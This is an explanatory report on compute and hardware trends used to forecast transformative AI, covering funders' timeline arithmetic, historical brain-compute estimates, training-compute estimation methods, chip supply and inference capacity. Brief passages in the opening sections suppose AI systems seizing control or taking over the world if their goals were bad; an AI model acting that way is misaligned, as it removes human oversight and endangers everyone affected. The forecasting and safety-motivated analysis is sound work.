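# Long-run compute and hardware trends in AI forecasting and longtermist priority-setting

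## The question and the terms it needs

Compute-based forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters project the amount of computation used to train AI systems, the price and supply of chips, and the efficiency of the methods, then estimate when these will together be enough to reach that level. Other forecasters extrapolate test results instead. Both groups estimate *AI timelines*, which are probability distributions over the date at which a given level of AI arrives. The most discussed level is *transformative AI*, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, though authors define the threshold differently.

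### Why a funder needs a date

Suppose a funder wants the arrival of transformative AI to go well and can afford either a ten-year research programme that would found a new academic field or a smaller project that would produce results in two years. Suppose also that work is worthless if it finishes after transformative AI arrives, which is too harsh but keeps the arithmetic simple. Each project then loses value in proportion to the chance that transformative AI arrives before it finishes, so the funder can't compare them without a view on when transformative AI will arrive.

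The philosopher Toby Ord does this calculation for a book in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought. He thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a 1-in-5 chance of coming sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its value. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, so a ten-year programme starting now keeps more than half of its value. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. On those odds, the two-year project keeps a little over 70% of its value and the ten-year programme about a quarter.

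So a funder who agrees with Kokotajlo should back the ten-year programme only if it would otherwise do about three times as much good as the alternative. For a funder who agrees with Ord, twice as much is enough. If the programme is in fact two and a half times as good, they will make opposite choices while agreeing on everything about the projects themselves. (Part of the gap is a matter of definitions. Kokotajlo's date is for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, which sounds like a later event.)

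Much of the interest in this question comes from longtermists. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks today. *Introduction to longtermism* argues that people who will live thousands of years from now matter as much as people alive today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that what we do now can predictably affect their lives. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, defend the stronger claim that in many situations our effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of what we do. They list guiding the development of AI among the actions that can reasonably be expected to help.

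Longtermists care about the date because the opportunity to guide AI may close. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by researchers at Forethought, describes two ways to use that opportunity. People can lower the chance that AI systems seize control, or they can improve the future that follows if AI systems don't, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The date also affects whom to try to influence. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, the researchers expect today's leading American companies to be in charge. If that happens in 2045, they think China and the United States are about equally likely to be leading.

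### Inputs, outputs and units

An *input measure* describes what developers put into AI systems, such as computation, chips or better algorithms. An *output measure* describes what a finished system can do, such as its score on a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test tasks) or its *time horizon*. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

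The research institute Epoch AI tracks both. According to its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year. These are all inputs. Epoch AI measures outputs with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the best score rises by 14 points a year.

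Most of the difficulty comes from mismatched units. A fivefold increase in computation has no obvious conversion into points, and the conversion rate may change over time. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Yet it gives a single growth rate for training computation since 2020. Reasoning models use more computation on each answer, so a measure of training alone may miss part of what changed.

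*Compute* is the usual word for the computation used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. A chip running at 10^12 FLOP/s performs 10^15 FLOP in a thousand seconds.

*Training compute* is the FLOP used to produce a model, and *inference compute* is the FLOP used to run it afterwards. Based on figures in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), training the 2012 image classifier AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, some 300 million times the roughly 1.5 × 10^9 FLOP needed to classify one picture. But a company trains a model once and then runs it constantly, and OpenAI noted that most neural-network compute in 2018 went to inference.

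An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, so at this pace it rises tenfold about every seventeen months.

Raw FLOP counts leave out improvements in method. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and *effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a four-part series of forum posts, cites a 2020 finding by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition result halved every 16 months. At that rate, a 10^20 FLOP training run 32 months after the reference date counts as 4 × 10^20 FLOP of effective compute.

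A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, size and training data. For example, if error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented figure), each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by about 11%. Such a formula can be very regular and still not show how low the error must be for a model to be able to run a laboratory.

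### From brain estimates to training runs

The input method predates all the systems it now covers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina because engineers had already written robot vision programs that do a similar job. Those programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer needs a billion instructions per second to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec then extrapolated from a century of data on the computing power that $1,000 buys and concluded that cheap machines with that much power would appear in the 2020s.

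He had been making estimates of this kind since the 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave a candid account of how they moved:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, at Apollo-programme expense | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
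| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The requirement rose a hundredfold, but most of the slippage came from the budget, which fell much further, from a few billion dollars to a thousand. The cost of computing, which he could measure, fell faster in the 1990s than he had projected, so it did not contribute to the slippage.

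The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation from different biological estimates. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, giving 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. This was 200 times Moravec's figure, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book of that year, he halved the requirement to 10^16 and kept the date, but estimated that a detailed simulation of every neuron would need about 10^19. He said that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, since someone still has to supply the software.

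Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, observed that Moravec's evidence came from fields such as chess, vision and speech recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing power, and had instead worked on problems that seemed limited by knowledge. Progress on those problems might not follow the speed of chips. Moravec answered that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", but granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received enormous machines overnight. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg suggested that the brain estimate might be 10 to 100 times too low.

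Moravec and Kurzweil tracked the computing power that a fixed sum buys. OpenAI shifted forecasters' attention to the compute used to train a single model, which its researchers argued in *AI and compute* was the measure most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the traditional pace of chip improvement, one doubling every two years, the increase would have been sevenfold. Most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

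In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey considered how long that willingness could last. He estimated that the cost of continuing the trend would reach the budget of a national megaproject, about 1% of US GDP, within 3.5 to 10 years. Growth slowed sooner than that. Using data to mid-2021, *Transformative AI and Compute* gives a doubling time of 6.2 months since 2012, although its figure for OpenAI's original period is 3.6 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while doubling every 6.2 months multiplies it by about 800. OpenAI had warned that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last.

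The forecasts of the 2020s combined these elements. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report estimates the probability that the compute to train a transformative model will be affordable by a given year. She estimated the compute required by analogy with the human brain and other biological yardsticks. To estimate the compute available, she multiplied FLOP per dollar, the dollars someone would spend on one training run, and the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Unlike Moravec, who had estimated how fast a computer must be to *run* a mind and given a decade, Cotra estimated the total computation needed to *train* one and gave a probability for each year.

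### What the two sides disagree about

People who favour inputs like their regularity. In OpenAI's longer data set, which goes back to 1959, training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, and the booms and busts of AI funding barely show. The pace changed abruptly in 2012, so the regularity holds only within an era. They also think inputs cause progress. Developers buy compute because it makes models better, and OpenAI's researchers found that within many domains it did so predictably. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues from history that methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Inputs are also visible in advance. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, so much of the hardware for 2028 is already under construction. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion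 site to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest by January 2028.

The opposing side can accept nearly all of this and still object that a forecaster who knows how much compute will exist in 2030 doesn't know how much is enough. Moravec's estimate of the requirement changed by a factor of 100 over his career, and Kurzweil's was higher still. Hanson goes further, arguing that if the missing ingredient is knowledge or a new idea, perhaps no amount of compute would be enough.

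Kurzweil answered the complaint about quantity by arguing that, when growth is exponential, even an error of several orders of magnitude shifts the date by relatively few years. The strength of this reply depends on the growth rate. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, being wrong by a factor of 100 shifts the date by just under three years. If spending levels off and only chips improve, at Epoch AI's 49% a year, the same error shifts it by more than eleven. Algorithmic progress would reduce both shifts. A funder weighing a ten-year programme can tolerate an error of three years but not one of eleven.

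Forecasters who prefer benchmarks also need a threshold, and nobody knows which score marks the point at which AI changes the world. They argue that a score at least measures ability, while compute is only an input used to produce it.

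## Measuring the compute used in training

Developers of the largest models rarely publish how many FLOP they used in training, so forecasters estimate the number from either the arithmetic that training requires or the chips used.

### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. It learns from *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. During training it must then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the cost of this backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass. At each layer the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the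 layer's input, and each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. Together the two passes cost 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens. The model has 175 billion parameters, so training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

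The formula is a shortcut and can be inaccurate. The original transformer, the 2017 model on which today's language models are based, had 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, which gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI added up the arithmetic layer by layer and got 7 × 10^18. The formula's estimate is more than a third too high because almost 30% of the parameters are in lookup tables that turn words into numbers, which takes no arithmetic. The error can be larger for *mixture-of-experts* models if the formula uses their total parameter count, because they send each token through only some of their parameters. The formula should count only those active parameters.

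### Counting the chips

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), roughly a hundred times what was needed to train GPT-3.

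Utilisation is often an informed guess. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Reported values range more widely, from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. The number format can matter more, because chips work faster when they store numbers with fewer digits. MedBERT's developers didn't report the format, and the resulting uncertainty was a factor of four. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count the arithmetic operations when it has enough information.

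Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by confidence. With 90% probability, a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true figure, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative, because outsiders know about the model's hardware and training time only from second-hand reports. The best estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as twice GPT-3's or as high as 6 × 10^26. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 31 is about two years of growth in either direction.

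When a company publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can still estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose scores and compute are both public, then finds how much compute would normally go with the new model's score. Studies of the relationship between compute and benchmark scores have to leave these estimates out, because the estimates already assume that relationship. The estimates also make forecasts based on compute less distinct from forecasts based on benchmarks, since a compute series that includes many of them partly reflects benchmark scores.

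### Fitting a growth rate

To turn individual estimates into a trend, a forecaster plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and draws the best-fitting straight line. The slope gives the growth rate. The fitting is routine, but the choice of models and start date makes a large difference, as Epoch AI found with data up to May 2024:

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
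|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at time of release | From 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | After 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | After 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models at release | After mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

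("Notable" models are highly cited, widely used, historically important or state of the art on a recognised benchmark.)

Language models probably grew so quickly after 2017 because they started small. Once they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds, around 2020, their growth slowed to a similar pace. A forecaster who extrapolated the 9.5-fold rate would be assuming that this catch-up growth would continue. The AlphaGo systems, two Go-playing programs that used most of their compute to simulate games, were so large for their time that including them makes later growth look slower.

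The intervals come from *bootstrapping*. The researchers draw a random sample from their list of models, allowing repeats, and refit the line. They do this about a thousand times, and the middle 90% of the slopes is the interval. It shows how much the result depends on which models happened to make the list. It can't show whether the list was the right one, and some of the intervals in the table don't even overlap. Bootstrapping also doesn't correct the error if analysts have underestimated the compute of all the recent models whose developers disclose little by the same factor.

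Small samples can also distort estimates of compute growth. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as much data as OpenAI had in 2018 and found that many analyses relying on OpenAI's growth rate had overestimated the rate of growth by a factor of about two.

Someone who used this method in 2020 would have predicted a range that included GPT-4's estimated training compute. Epoch AI estimates that, up to June 2020, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the ten largest. Starting from GPT-3, those rates put the largest model of March 2023 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The result is encouraging, but the test isn't demanding, because the range spans almost a factor of nine and the GPT-4 estimate is speculative.

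Epoch AI's dashboard gives a headline growth rate for training compute of fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Fivefold growth means a doubling every 5.2 months. The trend among the five largest language models has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI needs a thousand times today's compute would expect to wait five years at fourfold annual growth and a little under four years at sixfold. For AI models in general, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010 and attributes most of it to higher spending.

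### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Growth in training compute is easier to project when its causes are known. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each component of that growth, using 63 models released since 2018 that were each among the ten largest at the time. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips as the year before and ran them 1.53 times as long, and each chip was 1.41 times as fast.

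The components' growth rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, but the compute of the same group of models grew 4.2-fold, and the headline rate is fivefold. The gap between 3.6 and 4.2 arises because companies publish the number of chips for some models and the length of the run for others, so each component's trend is based on a different subset. When Epoch AI used only models with data on every component, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.2. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable figures and Epoch AI left it out. The remaining gap between 4.2-fold and fivefold probably arises because the headline rate covers language models since 2020, while the decomposition covers large models of every kind since 2018.

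Some of the increase in chip speed may be worth less than it looks, because Epoch AI counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on more precise 32-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's hardware tables, the chips that researchers were using in 2018 had an average peak speed about twelve times higher in the 16-bit format than in the 32-bit format. A developer who switched to 16-bit could therefore perform many more FLOP on the same hardware, though each operation was less precise.

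Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth, but they can't keep getting longer at this pace. If a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, starting earlier gives the chips more time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *L* years ending on that date delivers effective compute proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold. Then *g* is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, about 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own estimate.

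The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, training runs will reach the limit on their duration around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute can grow only if developers use more computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computing power used in frontier runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, only slightly faster than the world's stock of Nvidia chips has grown. Developers could respond by building bigger clusters sooner or by spreading one run over several sites.

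If training compute grows only 2.4-fold a year, errors about how much is needed will matter more to a funder, because misjudging that amount by a factor of 100 will move the forecast date by more than five years, compared with just under three under faster growth.

### When the better model uses less

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to follow this pattern. Instead, it very likely used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

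Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In *post-training*, developers refine it for particular uses, increasingly with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and is adjusted to favor what worked. For most language models, developers used to put a hundred times more compute into pre-training than post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much more post-training worthwhile, and Epoch AI estimates that these methods can produce the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, instead of spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, a developer could get an equally good model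 by spending $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments, while OpenAI was under pressure to release something because of competition, particularly from Anthropic's coding models.

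GPT-5 was an exception among OpenAI's models, but compute was growing slowly in leading models across the industry. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a more than fiftyfold increase over that period. The trend in the *largest* models continued because companies kept training bigger models, but these weren't always the most capable. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform its leading rivals. This is a serious problem for the headline series, because it selects models by size, while forecasters want to know how much compute goes into the most capable systems.

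The gap may close again. By one estimate, developers are increasing reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months, and after that a developer could scale it up only by scaling up the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it warned that training problems or a shortage of good training data could prevent this.

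### Compute outside the final run

All these figures cover only the run that produces the released model. Before it, a company pays for experiments, for generating training data and for models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how large the final runs are by comparison:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
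|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, became available only because both companies went public in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, whose cost is especially uncertain. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

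A company can put far more compute into developing a model while its measured training compute falls. This probably happened with GPT-5. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

Reinforcement learning makes even the final run's compute harder to estimate. A model generates many attempts at each problem, using about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and then trains on some or all of them. The six-FLOP formula no longer works unless the developer publishes how many attempts there were. Counting chips is also less reliable, because generating text uses them less efficiently than pre-training does, and Denain and Wu assume a much lower utilisation for this stage. When a large model writes the training text for a small one, Epoch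 AI leaves open whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one.

### The largest runs of 2026

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* urges researchers and engineers to publish their compute consistently, partly so that others can tell how much progress comes from scale and how much from better algorithms. The leading companies don't do this regularly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only one to have disclosed even its total capacity over time. It reported this capacity in electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that into a 17-fold increase in computing power, but only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, while the rest served users.

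The largest training run on public record is that of xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to a summary of findings that Epoch AI published in 2026 (xAI is now SpaceXAI). The entry may be out of date, since the largest data centre in the same summary is less than half the size of the largest on the November dashboard. If it is current, the known record is well below the trend. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 would have produced a run of between 2 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, four to fifteen times Grok 4's. Either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend, or companies have carried out bigger ones without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate them.

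Hardware capacity doesn't settle how much compute a model was trained with, because enough hardware exists for very large training runs. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and an H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. This upper limit for one site is only weak evidence of the compute used to train any actual model, especially as Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

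Counts of very large models are similarly uncertain. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated from earlier trends to project about 30 such models by the start of 2027, but nobody can check that number against models whose compute is secret. Spending is easier to follow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That sum covers both training and answering customers' requests, and companies rarely disclose the split.

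## Measuring chips and projecting their supply

Developers can't train models on more chips than manufacturers make, so forecasters project the supply of hardware as well as the compute developers use. They rely on four measures, which grow at different rates.

*Performance per chip* is the number of FLOP/s a chip can perform, and *price-performance* is the number of FLOP/s per dollar of hardware. *Computing power sold* is the combined FLOP/s of all AI chips sold in a quarter, and the *installed stock* is the combined FLOP/s of all those sold so far. Analysts usually express sales and stock in *H100-equivalents*, dividing each total by the FLOP/s of one Nvidia H100.

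| Measure | Recent growth | Longer or earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.6× a year since 2015 | 1.62× a year, 2007–2025 (Nvidia chips, 16-bit) |
| Price-performance | 1.49× a year since 2023 | About 1.3× a year since the early 2010s |
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024 | About 6× in 2023 |
| Installed stock | 3× in 2025 | 3.3× a year since 2022; 2.3× a year since 2019 for Nvidia alone |

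*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimated the rate for 2007 to 2025. The other rates come from Epoch AI.

### Faster chips and cheaper computing

Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for games. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs and fitted an exponential trend to each property:

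| Property | Growth per year, all chips | Doubling time | Growth per year, fastest chip of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 62.3% | 1.4 years | 68.7% |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.3 years | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 years | 29.6% |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.0 years | 22.7% |
| Power draw | 4.6% | 15 years | 8.6% |

(Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory.)

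The 16-bit trend includes gains that chip designers will struggle to repeat. Nvidia first added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Together the two changes raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. Without that gain, the fastest chips would have improved by roughly 48% a year over the whole period, not 69%. Nvidia has also given less chip space to 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific simulations need. The 64-bit speed of its best chips peaked in 2022.

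Chips have also become faster by using fewer bits for each number. Each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, there is little or no room to go lower.

Published growth rates differ mainly because analysts treat these changes differently. "Huang's law", a rule of thumb named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares new chips at 4 bits with old ones at 16 and gives nearly double the growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Other analysts' estimates are 26 to 37 percentage points lower than Del Sozzo and colleagues' because they include rarely used devices and put Tensor Core speeds in a separate series. All of these figures are based on theoretical peak performance.

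Computing has become cheaper even though chips have become more expensive. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. This comparison makes progress look unusually fast because Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores between the two chips. At Epoch AI's longer-term rate of doubling about every 2.5 years, computation per dollar would have increased about fivefold over those six years.

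The recent rate of 49% a year may not be a steady trend either. Epoch AI finds that price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. After ten years, a dollar would buy 54 times as much computing power if price-performance grew 49% a year, but 16 times as much if it doubled every 2.5 years. A forecaster who fits the trend to a period that includes one new generation could be wrong by a factor of three.

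Buyers also pay for the servers, networks and buildings that chips need. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* uses the price customers pay for Nvidia's chips and the price Google pays its suppliers for its in-house chips, called TPUs. Neither price includes these other costs. Older chips can also keep their value in a shortage. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that renting an H100 costs more today than it did several years ago. Someone who rents computing power may therefore see none of the improvement that the price-performance series shows.

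### Sales and stock

Computing power sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy H100s. Growth has been much slower since 2024. It may have slowed further within that period, but Epoch AI says this further slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

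A single company's chip sales can change quickly, and counting only chips can understate the growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer TPUs were more powerful, the computing power it shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

The installed stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and it can grow faster than sales, which are growing 2.5-fold a year, for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies a gain of 10 million from a base of about 5 million. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold, buyers will add 25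 million in 2026 and the stock will reach 40 million, 2.7 times its size at the start of the year, then grow 2.6-fold in 2027. The stock's growth rate approaches that of sales, so a forecaster who extrapolates 3.3-fold growth is assuming that sales growth will speed up again.

Analysts can't easily count scrapped chips, but this matters little while the stock is growing so fast. At 2.5-fold annual growth, all the chips that existed four years ago amount to less than 3% of today's total. Chips that old are also rarely used to train leading models. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a given leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock of Nvidia chips alone has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

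### Why running a model needs its own measure

FLOP/s is a reasonable guide to how many models developers can train, but a poor one to how much work those models can do afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for *agentic inference* (running models that carry out long tasks using software tools) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 reads roughly 3.5 trillion bytes a second and performs roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second. With a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters, it would take about 20 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.07 milliseconds to do the 1.4 × 10^11 operations for one token. When the chip is serving one user, the speed of writing therefore rises almost in proportion to memory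 speed and hardly depends on arithmetic speed.

Operators waste less of the chip by serving many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once to produce a token for each user. But each user's session has its own working record, which the chip must store and read again for every new token. An agent that has been working for hours has a long record, so fewer sessions fit in the chip's memory. Training avoids most of this problem because it processes many tokens together.

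Large models also must be split across several chips, which exchange partial results at each layer before any can start the next. If a model has 100 layers and each exchange takes 20 microseconds, communication adds 2 milliseconds to every token, however fast the chips are. In *AI chips*, Epoch AI describes its new index of inference performance, which compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

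CNAS reports that the combined bandwidth of the specialised memory in AI chips has recently been growing more than fourfold a year, and each generation of chips carries more of this memory. This growth and better links between chips most likely explain the 4.6-fold figure. Based on the long record of single chips, we would have expected inference to fall behind, because memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic performance.

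If both rates lasted three years, inference capacity would grow 97-fold and 8-bit compute 18-fold. A single year's comparison is weak evidence for this projection, but forecasters who want to estimate how much work AI systems will do should still adjust the FLOP/s series before using it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that users' demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

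### How large a run could 2030 support?

The most detailed projection of physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). For each input, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 and how much of it one developer could obtain, then calculated the largest training run that amount would allow. They assumed that one developer could get 10% to 40% of the supply of power and chips, and they considered runs of two to nine months.

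| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacture | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | No fixed quantity | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

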